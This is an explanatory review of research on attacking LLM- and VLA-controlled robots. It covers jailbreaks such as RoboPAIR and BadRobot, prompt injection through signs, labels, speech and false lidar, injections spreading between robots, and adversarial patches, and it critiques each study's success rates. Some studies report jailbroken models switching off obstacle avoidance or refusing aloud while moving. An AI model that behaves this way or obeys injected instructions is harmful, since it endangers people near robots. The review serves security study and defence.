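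These are ordinary programming mistakes, similar to those in DDS products and industrial controllers, and none involves deceiving a model. But an intruder who controls a model server can send the robot any movement commands in the format it expects. SROS2 would not protect the LeRobot connection, which does not use DDS. A hospital could therefore set up SROS2 correctly while its robot still receives movement commands over an unprotected link.

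### Harms cross layers, and defences mostly do not

Gong and colleagues built a scheme to show where such problems begin and where they cause damage. They started from 290 candidate papers, kept 118 after reading them in full, and classified 96. The scheme's four layers widen from the model to society.

| Layer | What it covers | Example in the stockroom |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The model's parameters and training | A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor |
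| Embodied system | The robot's own chain from sensors to motors, including middleware | A laser hides a person from the lidar |
| Supporting ecosystem | Cloud services, networks, outside software and other robots | An intruder rewrites plans on their way from the cloud |
| Governance impact | Responsibility, regulation and public trust | Nobody can establish who caused an injury |

The researchers place each risk in the layer where it enters, even if the harm appears in another. A tampered model and a tampered SROS2 package may both cause a collision, but the model belongs to the first layer and the package to the third. Feng and colleagues divide the robot differently. They give middleware its own layer and have no layer for responsibility. They find that failures rarely stay in the layer where they started.

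Gong and colleagues' main criticism is that defences usually work only in the layer where somebody notices the harm. A monitor may block a dangerous movement, but it does not remove a backdoor from the model or repair a cloud service that keeps sending bad plans. In the stockroom, a rule against driving to the loading bay would stop that delivery but leave the notice on the shelf, where it could mislead the next robot.

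This finding follows partly from the method, because a scheme that assigns each defence to a single layer tends to make defences look local. Local defences can also be useful. If the last check before the motors reliably stops dangerous movements, people nearby are safer even if nobody finds the cause. The criticism matters most for harms that no movement limit can prevent, such as a delivery to the wrong patient.

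Liu and colleagues separately counted 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences and found a similar pattern. Attack research concentrates on perception and on the interfaces that turn a model's output into actions, while defence research concentrates on checking actions as the robot runs. Memory, middleware and communication between robots have had much less attention. The researchers caution that such counts measure what people study, not how often attacks happen.

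Another mismatch is that defences for the model itself often need its internal parameters, according to Gong and colleagues, and a hospital that rents a model over the internet does not have them. Responsibility is also split between the model's provider, the robot's maker, the company that installed it, the cloud operator and the hospital. After the gloves went to the loading bay, the hospital might have Nav2's log but not the prompt or the model's reply, which would be on another company's servers if that company had kept them.

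## Can words in the surroundings make a robot move?

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether words can divert real and simulated robots the way the notice on shelf three diverts the stockroom robot. Words often divert robots in simulators. On physical robots, the clearest successes came when the attacker spoke to the robot as its user. Most tests of signs with real cameras have scored the model's answers without letting a robot act on them.

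### Jailbreaks and injections

An attacker can use words to jailbreak a model or to inject a prompt. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into material that the model reads as data, such as a sign, a label or speech that the microphone picks up. A nurse who tricks the stockroom robot into blocking a fire exit is jailbreaking it. The visitor who taped up the notice injected a prompt, and the nurse in that case was one of the victims.

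Jailbreaks and the notice need different defences. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against jailbreaks but does little against the notice, because driving to the loading bay is a normal job, not a harmful request. To resist the notice, the robot needs rules about who may give it orders.

Some attacks combine the two. Liu and colleagues list an "indirect environmental jailbreak" from 2025, in which the forbidden request reaches the model through its surroundings. They record only simulated tests of it. Speech is also hard to classify because a robot that obeys any voice treats every passer-by as a user.

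### The first jailbroken robots

At the University of Pennsylvania, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, attacked three systems with different levels of access:

- NVIDIA's Dolphins, an openly downloadable self-driving model that answers questions about short road videos (white-box)
- a Clearpath Jackal, the small wheeled vehicle, with GPT-4o as its planner (gray-box)
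- a Unitree Go2 robot dog, whose voice mode passes the user's words to GPT-3.5 (black-box).

They wrote seven harmful tasks for each system, such as driving into pedestrians, blocking an emergency exit or entering a forbidden area. They tried each kind of attack five times on each task.

The RoboPAIR method uses language models to search for a jailbreak. One model proposes a wording and the robot's model responds. Two other models then score how harmful the response is and whether the robot could run the code in it. The first model uses the scores to improve its wording, for up to ten rounds. PAIR, an older method for attacking chatbots, does not check the code, and it often produced stories or calls to functions that the robot did not have.

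The table shows how many of 35 attempts succeeded.

| Kind of attack | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Asking again with less context after a refusal | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template written by hand | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The Go2 physically carried out the actions, and the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if it did. Dolphins produced only written plans, so no car moved.

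The success rates measure how often the robot obeyed, not whether anyone was injured. For the task of delivering a bomb, the Go2 walked forward a metre and sat down, which is harmless without a bomb. Whether walking forward is harmful depends on what the robot is carrying and who is standing in front of it, which Robey and colleagues see as the main problem. A model trained to recognise harmful text may not take that into account. This explains why asking again with less context worked in 101 of 105 attempts, almost as well as the automated search.

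One variant of the attack also made the Go2's model switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, which shows why a model should not be able to call protective functions.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* is partly right that jailbreaking methods like RoboPAIR take a lot of computing and require significant access to the target. Before attacking the Go2, the Pennsylvania team got the robot's model to reveal Unitree's hidden instructions, then used them to search for jailbreaks offline. But the two simpler attacks needed no search. The team told NVIDIA, Clearpath and Unitree about its findings before publishing them.

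### A refusal in words and a movement in code

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had released a similar study, *BadRobot* (2024), about three months earlier. They call it the first successful jailbreak of a real-world robotic system, while the Pennsylvania team claims the first jailbreak of a commercial robot in use. Both claims can be true, because the earlier team built its own control system around two robot arms.

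The attacker in *BadRobot* talks to the robot as any user would and knows nothing about its model. The researchers wrote 277 harmful requests in seven categories, including physical harm, privacy violations and sabotage. They first tried 100 jailbreaks from the internet, which worked less often than plain requests. With GPT-4-turbo, plain requests led to a harmful action 25 per cent of the time, while the jailbreaks did so 1 to 14 per cent of the time. The jailbreaks often made the model stop acting as a robot, so it produced text about the harmful act but no movement.

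The researchers then designed three attacks for robots. These succeeded in 65 to 83 per cent of attempts on GPT-4-turbo and 45 to 54 per cent on GPT-4o. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and two other models that can read images, LLaVA-1.5 and Yi-Vision. Across all five models, success rates ranged from 36 to 88 per cent.

One weakness is that the model's reply has separate fields for what the robot says and what it does. Sometimes the model put a refusal in the first field and the forbidden movement in the second. Downstream software reads only the action field, so a robot could refuse a request aloud while its arm carried it out. *BadRobot* partly attributes this to safety training, which includes much more ordinary language than code.

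In a test with LLaVA-1.5, software that compared the model's words with its action cut the success rate of the attack exploiting this weakness from 36 to 21 per cent. A stricter rule would discard any action that accompanies a refusal. That rule would not help when the model fails to recognise the danger and complies in both words and action, as it sometimes did when a request described only the movement and not the harm.

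For the physical test, GPT-4-turbo controlled a UR3e arm from Universal Robots and a smaller myCobot arm. The researchers made 35 attempts with each attack. The arms carried out the harmful command in 68.57 per cent of attempts on average. They also obeyed 22.85 per cent of openly harmful requests made without any trick, which is worrying too.

These tests assumed that the attacker could get to the robot, that a dangerous object was within its reach, and that no basic safety monitoring was running, all of which a hospital can control.

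### Newer models and teams of robots

OpenAI has since replaced the models in these two studies. Liu and colleagues list Blindfold, a 2026 jailbreak that works at the level of actions and that its developers tested in simulation and on a real robot. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2. Their main target, though, was GPT-3.5-turbo, because they consider it typical of the models in the Go2's voice system. A robot on sale may run a much older model than the newest chatbots do.

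One attack targets a team of robots that coordinate in ordinary language. The attacker talks to a single robot and jailbreaks it, and that robot then passes the harmful instruction to the others in its messages. For the other robots this is a prompt injection, because the instruction arrives as a routine message from a teammate.

The tests covered three situations: a warehouse patrol with assigned zones, a hospital where robots must not film in private areas, and a convoy carrying dangerous cargo. They ran in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator with ROS 2 messages. The paper also describes physical experiments through Unitree's control software, but its headline figures do not separate physical robots from simulated ones.

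The researchers scored the attack on three scales from 0 to 1. "Obedience" reached 1.00, "infectiousness" 0.90 and "stealthiness" 0.81, and in the fastest case the attack took over every robot in three rounds of messages. These are peak values and not averages, and obedience has a narrow definition:

$$O = \frac{\text{attacker's messages that the first robot accepted and carried out}}{\text{attacker's messages that it accepted}}$$

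If the robot accepted two of ten harmful messages and carried out both, its obedience score would be 1.00. Infectiousness measures how far the behaviour spreads without further help from the attacker. Stealthiness measures how little visible communication the attack needs, so a score of 0.81 does not mean that 81 per cent of human guards would miss it.

The more important finding is the spread itself, which SROS2 would not stop because the instruction travels in messages that the robots have permission to exchange. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), from researchers in Arizona and Estonia, tested injections into a robot team's task instructions and through its perception software. The injections made the robots take actions the attacker wanted and complete less of their real task. How often the attacks succeeded also depended on how the system divided work among its language models, so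 the design of the team matters as well as the choice of model.

### Signs in front of a camera

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed and simulated signs on three systems that use a model to interpret camera images. One system chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, one helped a drone find a particular police car, and one drove a car. They ran each system with GPT-4o and with InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

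Signs with casually chosen instructions often failed. In two examples, the driving system stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed. The researchers therefore used software to search for wording and colours that changed the model's answer across many pictures of the same kind of scene. Wording mattered more than appearance, and without the search for wording, the attack on the police-car system with GPT-4o never worked.

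They also tested the signs on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle parked directly in front of it, so the correct answer was to stop. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The pictures in the first three rows were not used in the search.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
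| Finding a police car, simulated pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, real road pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL when there was no sign, but more when there was one. Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o reads text better. InternVL chose the dangerous driving action in a third of the pictures even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

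The researchers used a real small vehicle with a camera and printed signs in changing light, but they scored the model's answers to photographs from that camera. The 87.8 and 92.5 per cent are therefore rates of wrong commands, not collisions. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

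In the strongest test of movement, the model's choices steered a simulated drone during flight. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when that roof had a sign.

The attacker in this study can query the same model beforehand and knows the instructions the robot's developer gave it. A visitor who writes a sign on the spot has neither advantage, but one person could prepare a sign for many others to print. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on the driving system, so a bystander who reads only English might not notice anything wrong.

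### Where the text hangs

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, focused on where to place the text, which has to be visible from a moving camera and on an object that looks as if it belongs there. Their method, PI3D, uses a language model to suggest positions for an object such as a whiteboard, and a different model then describes the scene. The attack succeeds if the description follows the text on the object, for example by calling a suburban street a library.

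In three virtual environments, PI3D succeeded in about 58 to 67 per cent of pictures on average, depending on the models and the camera's route. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest model used to describe the scenes, was misled in 57.5 and 61.5 per cent of pictures on the two kinds of route, only slightly less often than Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

The researchers then put real objects in an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. The attack succeeded in 55.8 per cent of 216 pictures with GPT-4o mini and 52.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 216 pictures include copies that the researchers blurred, cropped or otherwise altered in five ways. If they altered every photograph in all five ways, only 36 of the pictures were originals.

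No robot moved in this study. A wrong description could mislead a planner that relies on it, but a robot with lidar might still avoid a staircase that its language model described as a flat floor.

Li and Chen also tested five defences. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the picture lowered the attacks' success rate from 63–65 per cent to 43–49 per cent. Checking whether the object's position looked physically odd lowered it to about 40 per cent. When they asked the model to report any picture that contained instructions, it missed every attack and raised false alarms on 13.9 per cent of clean pictures.

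### False orders for a robot with a task

In *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, by Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), the attacker sent false orders through the channel meant for the robot's operator. GPT-4o controlled a simulated robot that had to find a red can in a room. The model received a camera picture, a map of lidar distances and a written human instruction.

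The researchers replaced the human instruction with one that was either obviously harmful, such as telling the robot to drive until it hit a wall, or sensible-sounding but contrary to the task. They did this in 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of cases and recorded how often the model recognised the attacks.

Without a defence, GPT-4o recognised 19 to 33 per cent of the obvious attacks and none of the plausible ones. The researchers added a warning that the instruction might come from an attacker, and asked the model to judge each input before acting. With these changes, it recognised 21 to 40 per cent of the obvious attacks and 13 to 54 per cent of the plausible ones, but took about 24 per cent longer to respond on average.

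Zhang, Kong and colleagues summarise this as an overall improvement of 30.8 per cent. That number averages relative changes in detection, task performance, response time and the amount of text processed, so it does not mean the robot was 30.8 per cent safer. The recognition rates are more informative. They show that the defended model still missed at least 46 per cent of the plausible attacks.

The warning may also make the model question legitimate requests, such as a nurse's change to an order halfway through, because the operator's requests in this system arrive through the same channel. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) examines the same design, in which sensor data goes straight to an outside model and the model's output drives the robot.

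### Labels, speech and false distances in one ROS 2 robot

The most detailed experiment on a ROS 2 robot is *RIPA*, which Nima Dorzhiev of Pennsylvania State University published in June 2026. It used a simulated TurtleBot3, the small research robot that earlier studies drove into obstacles. Software read the text on objects and passed it to a language model, which chose a movement. A ROS 2 node then turned that choice into velocity messages. The robot was supposed to drive to zone A, and an attack succeeded if it drove to zone B.

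Dorzhiev tested three injected texts on five models, with 100 runs for each combination. One text was an open command to drop the earlier instruction. The other two imitated the formatting that separates parts of a model's input, so that the attacker's words looked like part of the system. When the label contained no attack, all five models drove to zone A every time.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Open override | Imitated system message | Imitated input template |
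|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284, about 13 active at a time | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Model size did not predict resistance. The 70-billion-parameter model failed as completely as the smallest one, while two models in between resisted the open override. Dorzhiev suggests that those two had been trained to reject certain phrases but not imitated formatting. The experiment cannot prove this, because the models also came from different families and ran on different companies' servers.

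Dorzhiev set the models to choose the most likely output each time, so most of the 100 runs repeated the same result. A rate of 100 per cent therefore means only that one text reliably works on one model. Testing 100 different texts would reveal more about what an attacker could achieve.

Repetition did help in one case, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash seemed completely vulnerable to the imitated template after five runs, but the attack succeeded in 61 per cent of 100 runs. Dorzhiev therefore recommends at least 100 runs, a fair criticism of studies that use five. But 15 of the 100 runs timed out because the server was slow, and they counted as failed attacks. The attack succeeded in 72 per cent of the 85 runs that returned an answer.

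The design also makes the robot unusually easy to divert, because its legitimate order comes from the label too. Anyone who can replace the label could simply write the other zone on it. The stockroom robot is harder to divert because the notice has to override the nurse's order. The results show that a model can pick the wrong one of two instructions in the same text, but they don't show how often a sign overrides a separate order from a user.

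### Three ways in

*RIPA* compares three channels. For the visual channel, Dorzhiev made five pictures of text on a computer, one of them blurred, and text-recognition software recovered the wording of all five. The test did not include a crooked label in poor light, and problems with the camera connection prevented a full test with a real camera.

For the audio channel, the Whisper program transcribed computer-generated speech. Dorzhiev tested it only with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 runs per text. Two of the three texts succeeded in every run, and the third succeeded in 29 and timed out in one. The third text's transcript had a word error rate of 91.7 per cent, but the model still inferred what the attacker wanted, so garbled wording is not a reliable protection. Dorzhiev transcribed each recording once and reused the result, so the test does not cover background noise or distance from the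 microphone.

In the lidar channel, the attacker publishes false laser scans on a ROS 2 topic. A node turns each scan's 360 distances into a short description of eight directions, which goes into the model's system prompt, the part that sets out its role and situation. The robot turned when there was a false obstacle in front. It stopped when there were false obstacles on all sides, and when there were false obstacles in seven directions and a clear path ahead. Each attack worked in all 30 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

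The first two results reflect the model's lack of another source to check the scan against, not bad judgement, since a careful driver with the same information would do the same. In the remaining case, a rule about being boxed in outweighed the clear path. Dorzhiev expected a 100 per cent rate for this reason.

As Dorzhiev acknowledges, anyone able to publish these scans could also send velocity messages directly, though a false scan leaves more consistent records. The experiment had no live lidar, so no real scans conflicted with the false ones.

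### A filter that stops what it knows

Dorzhiev also built a filter that checks text before it reaches the model, but it does not inspect the lidar channel. On the known attack patterns, the filter lowered the attacks' average success rate from 83.5 per cent to 0. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised texts and tried each 30 times. In 58 of these 570 trials, or 10.2 per cent, the text got past the filter and diverted the robot.

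The successes behind that average all came from two of the 19 texts, which worked in 58 of their 60 trials. An attacker who found either one would have no reason to use the others. Three more texts got past the filter, but the model did not follow them, though a different model might have.

The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but this is weak evidence that it rarely blocks legitimate ones. If it wrongly blocked a share $p$ of harmless commands, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 20 independent tries would be $(1-p)^{20}$. For $p = 0.14$:

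$$(1-0.14)^{20} = 0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$$

A filter that wrongly blocks 14 per cent of harmless commands would still pass this test about one time in 20. At that rate, a stockroom robot that receives 50 orders a day would reject about seven of them, and the staff might soon switch the filter off. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, Dorzhiev would need about 300 harmless commands without a false alarm. The 20 commands were also simple instructions naming one zone, whereas nurses make more varied requests.

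### Public demonstrations

In 2026, two security teams showed physical robots reacting to words. Neither team published how many trials it ran, so the demonstrations show that an attack can work but not how often.

At the CYBERSEC 2026 conference in Taiwan, VicOne researchers used a robot dog with a VLA model they had trained. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that the dog took up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and made a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a smiling woman. A researcher then laid a conference flyer with words about combat over the woman's picture, and the dog threw a punch.

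The flyer also covered part of the picture, so the words may not have been the only cause. Repeating the test with a blank flyer, and with one about something harmless, would separate the two explanations. VicOne had also taught the model to link pictures to these gestures, including the fighting pose, so the result says little about robots on sale. (The next section deals with printed patterns that mislead such models without using readable words.)

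VicOne's chief executive told iThome that nobody can control everything in a robot's field of view, and that attacks on models have almost no CVE entries. A hospital that checks its robot against CVE lists could therefore find a flaw in the robot's DDS software but no mention that a sign can redirect its planner.

In the Black Hat demonstration in August, a team called BT6 used a Unitree Go2 with two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, Google DeepMind's reasoning model for robots. According to Antipov, the attackers used only the robot's normal camera and microphone, without stolen passwords or changes to its firmware. They compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after someone spoke near it, and found that the speech could make it choose more aggressive actions. In another test, they showed the camera a QR code containing an instruction to run at a person, and the robot's behaviour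 changed noticeably.

The BT6 test comes closer than the VicOne test to a passer-by attacking a commercial robot, because BT6 used a robot on sale and a model that other developers can use. But the team chose how to connect the two, and the result may depend on the connecting software. A developer could, for example, prevent text in a QR code from reaching the model as an instruction.

BT6 sorted the failures into three groups. In some, the robot moved against its task or its safety rules. In others, the robot in effect took its orders from the attacker's words instead of the operator. In the rest, the robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted the operator's later commands because of something it had heard or seen earlier. A nurse's order to stop may fail if it has to pass through the same model, so the stop button should act on the motors without the model.

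## How easily can a vision-language-action model be misled or tampered with?

An adversarial patch is a printed or rendered pattern that an attacker computes to make a vision model err. Unlike the signs in the previous section, it needs no words, and to a person it looks like a colourful sticker. VLA models are an obvious target because they turn camera images directly into movement. In simulators, researchers have used patches to make several of these models fail almost every task, mostly by using the models' internal parameters. Patches also disrupted real robot arms in the few tests done, though usually less completely.

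### How a picture becomes a movement

Suppose the stockroom robot's arm runs OpenVLA, and a nurse asks it to put a box of gloves in a tray. At each step the model outputs seven values: three that shift the hand, three that rotate it and one for the gripper. It chooses these values much as a language model chooses its next word. The system splits the permitted range of each movement into 256 equal bins, and the model picks one bin for each value (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*). Software then converts each choice, called an action token, back into a movement. Picking the neighbouring bin barely changes the movement, so an attack has to push the choice many bins away or keep pushing it in the same direction.

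Two other models, π0 and its successor π0.5, use flow matching. They start with random numbers and refine them into an action chunk over several small steps. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, write each step as:

$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau} = A^{\tau} + \Delta\tau\; v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

$A^{\tau}$ is the unfinished chunk, and $o$ contains the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. The model computes $v_\theta$, the direction in which to change the numbers in the chunk. This is called a velocity, but it is not the speed of the arm. π0 takes ten steps, so $\Delta\tau$ is 0.1. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), this method gives smoother movements than predicting tokens because it doesn't round values to bins.

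An early error can grow inside this calculation. Suppose one number in the chunk starts at 0.9 and should end at 0.4. The correct velocity is −0.5, so each of the ten steps subtracts 0.05. If a patch makes the first velocity wrong by 1, the number is off by 0.1 after that step. The error would stay at 0.1 if the other nine velocities didn't change, but the model computes each velocity from the current numbers, so they change too. When Tae and Lee disturbed the picture at a single early step and used clean pictures afterwards, the deviation shrank at first and then grew about threefold.

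Errors also build up over a task. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RobustVLA* that a VLA model learns from a fixed set of recordings, so one wrong movement can put the arm somewhere the recordings never covered, where the next movement is more likely to be wrong too. They cite theory that such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

The harm an error does depends on whether the robot can recover from it. Suppose a robot arm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each of 200 steps. If it always recovers at once, it loses 0.2 steps on average, but if it never recovers, it loses about 19. In a task of 400 steps, the average losses are 0.4 and about 70. Real robots fall somewhere between these extremes, and some recover poorly. When Guo and colleagues added random noise of 2.5 per cent of the permitted range to π0's movements, it completed only 52.4 per cent of its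 simulated tasks, and at 5 per cent it completed none.

### Failure without an attack

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, the household simulator from the *Phantom Menace* tests. OpenVLA often fails there even without an attack. Wang and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 23.5 per cent, ranging from 11.6 per cent on the object tasks to 46.3 per cent on the long ones. Newer models do much better. *VLAFlow* (2026) lists success rates of 97.1 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 76.5 per cent for OpenVLA.

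A raw failure rate can therefore make a weak attack look strong. Tae and Lee count only the tasks that the robot would otherwise have completed:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{attack}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

$S_{\text{clean}}$ is the share of tasks the robot completes normally, and $S_{\text{attack}}$ is the share it completes under attack. OpenVLA normally completes 53.7 per cent of the long tasks, so a patch that made it fail 60 per cent of them would remove about a quarter of its successes. The same failure rate would remove well over half of OpenVLA-OFT's successes, because it normally completes 94.5 per cent of the long tasks.

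Researchers also need to test an ordinary sticker, because any object in the picture could block part of the scene or distract the model. Wang and colleagues used a patch of random noise for this test, and it raised OpenVLA's failure rate only from 23.5 to 28.3 per cent.

These rates do not measure danger, because they count all task failures alike, whether the robot runs out of time, closes its gripper on empty air, or sweeps a glass bottle off the table.

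### Printed patches

Wang and colleagues computed their patches with full access to OpenVLA's parameters, which anyone can download. The patches covered 5 per cent of the picture and did not hide the robot or the objects. The strongest kind made OpenVLA fail 100 per cent of simulated tasks in all four LIBERO groups. The researchers computed this kind on the version of OpenVLA for long tasks, but it worked equally well on the versions for the other three groups.

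They then printed a patch and tested it on a real UR10e arm with one fixed camera, in 100 trials of tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The arm failed in 43 per cent of the trials. They counted only tasks that the arm could do without the patch, so most of those failures can be attributed to it. During successful attacks the arm also moved erratically, which could endanger anyone nearby.

That method uses recordings of complete tasks, which a visitor to the stockroom would struggle to get. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who had only the first 10 to 40 camera images but still needed information from inside the model. With 30 images, the patches produced an average failure rate of 81 per cent in simulation.

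This team, led by Xiaofei Wang, also has the clearest result on a physical robot. It placed an 18-centimetre printed square patch in view of the camera above a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA, and ran two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without.

| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch | Share of normal successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% | 83% |
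| Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% | 86% |

The arm failed 88 and 92 per cent of the time with the patch, but it also failed 28 and 42 per cent of the time without it, so the attacked results alone would overstate the patch's effect. The patch was still very damaging. It was also large, upright and facing the camera, so hospital staff would have a fair chance of noticing it.

The team's simulation results are harder to interpret. They define attack success as the share of runs that fail, and one older attack they tested scored 12 per cent on the long tasks. But in the 2024 study, OpenVLA failed 46.3 per cent of those tasks without any patch, so the two teams cannot have measured failure in the same way.

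### Patterns on the objects

A flat patch loses much of its effect when viewed from another angle. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the pattern on the surface of the object the robot has to handle, so it moves with the object. They also used the models' parameters. The table gives the average failure rates in LIBERO, and the last column applies Tae and Lee's formula to them.

| Model | Ordinary object | Random pattern | Computed pattern | Share of normal successes lost |
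|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 84% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 75% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 68% |

Painting the object plain red, green, yellow or blue also had little effect, so a change of colour alone did not explain the models' failures.

In a second version, the attacker tried to steer the arm towards the wrong place. The models' outputs came close to the movements the attacker wanted, and the failure rates were slightly higher than in the table. A robot that reaches for a particular wrong object is a different problem from one that flails, because its movements may look deliberate to anyone watching.

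For the physical test, Chen and colleagues 3D-printed the objects and used a Franka Panda arm with one camera, repeating each task 100 times. As they shifted the object's position, the arm failed between 66.8 and 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 40.8 to 50.8 per cent for flat patches. This supports their argument that a pattern on the object holds up better. However, it is unclear how much of the 67 per cent the pattern caused, because they give no failure rate for the same arm with ordinary objects. An attacker would also have to swap or repaint the right object, which is easier for a supplier of glove boxes than for a passer-by.

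### Are flow-matching models harder to attack?

Guo and colleagues reported that π0 was more robust than other VLA models. They tested it under 17 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, extra objects, reworded instructions and noise in the movements. On average π0 completed 62.6 per cent of its tasks, 27.9 percentage points more than OpenVLA and 5.1 more than π0-fast.

The comparison with OpenVLA exaggerates the benefit of flow matching, since OpenVLA starts from a much lower success rate. π0-fast is a better comparison because it uses the same underlying vision-language model as π0 but produces tokens. Against π0-fast, the advantage of flow matching is about 5 points. The disturbances were also mostly ones that could happen by accident, and none was a patch computed to defeat π0.

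Tae and Lee computed such patches. Earlier attacks, which targeted the finished movement or the model's internal description of the image, hardly worked on π0. The two that Tae and Lee tested reduced its normal successes by 13.2 and 25.3 per cent. Their own patch, which disturbed the refinement steps between that description and the movement, reduced them by 99.8 per cent under the same conditions.

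Patches that disturbed one of the first six of the ten steps made nearly every task fail. Those that disturbed one of the last four had almost no effect, because an error that late has little time to grow.

The patch sat on the gripper and filled about 2 per cent of the wrist camera's picture. π0.5 withstood a patch of this size better, but one covering about 8 per cent of the picture eliminated 99.3 per cent of its normal successes. In the five runs that the researchers examined closely, the gripper closed within the first seven movements, before it had reached anything, whereas it normally closed at about the 46th. The arm then moved around with its gripper shut, and its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres.

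All of this happened in simulation. Tae and Lee pasted the patch into the image at the same spot each time and did not print it or test it under real lighting. The fixed position is less artificial than it sounds, because a wrist camera always sees the gripper in the same place, but someone would have to stick the patch on the robot.

The two findings are compatible. π0 copes better than OpenVLA with random disturbances, but an attacker who has its parameters can still make it fail almost every task. Flow matching is therefore a reason to expect fewer accidents, but not much protection against attacks. *Tex3D* supports this, since π0 lost a somewhat smaller share of its successes than OpenVLA but still lost most of them.

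### Attacking a model without its parameters

A hospital might adapt a public model to its own robot and keep the result private. An attacker would then have to compute the patch on a similar model and hope that it also works on the hospital's. The table shows how well this kind of transfer worked in LIBERO, again as a share of normal successes lost.

| Attack | Computed on | Tested on | Share of normal successes lost |
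|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*When Robots Obey the Patch*) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 94% |
| Object pattern (*Tex3D*) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 65% |
| Object pattern (*Tex3D*) | π0 | π0.5 | 54% |
| Object pattern (*Tex3D*) | OpenVLA | π0 | 37% |
| Gripper patch (*DRIFT*) | π0.5 | π0 | 25% |
| Gripper patch (*DRIFT*) | π0 | π0.5 | 9% |

The first row comes from *When Robots Obey the Patch* by Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025). They designed their patch to disturb features that related models share, and used no information about the target except its public name. The patch cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent, whereas the best older patch had left it at 41.25 per cent.

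OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, so this was a favourable case for the attacker. The patch was less effective against four versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each trained on a single group of tasks, which still completed 43.5 per cent of their tasks on average. Lu and colleagues also list "physical" results, but these come from the simulator, not a robot. They computed those patches on a model trained with real-world recordings, and OpenVLA-OFT completed 40.25 per cent of its tasks when tested against them.

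Patches are less effective on models unrelated to the one they were made for. When Wang and colleagues tried their OpenVLA patches on LLaRA, a different VLA model, LLaRA's failure rate rose by at most 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on task difficulty. Keeping the parameters private therefore gives some protection to a model built from scratch, but much less to a lightly adapted copy of a public model, which a hospital is more likely to have.

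### Changed instructions

Wording can also disrupt a VLA model, even without an attacker. π0 normally completed 96 per cent of Guo and colleagues' tasks, but only 78.7 per cent when they changed individual words, 84.7 per cent when they changed the sentence structure, and 79.2 per cent when they added ambiguous or distracting text. A nurse who phrases an order unusually could cause a similar failure. In the researchers' tests on a real arm, speech recognition errors made the robot try to put a cup beside the table instead of beside a plate.

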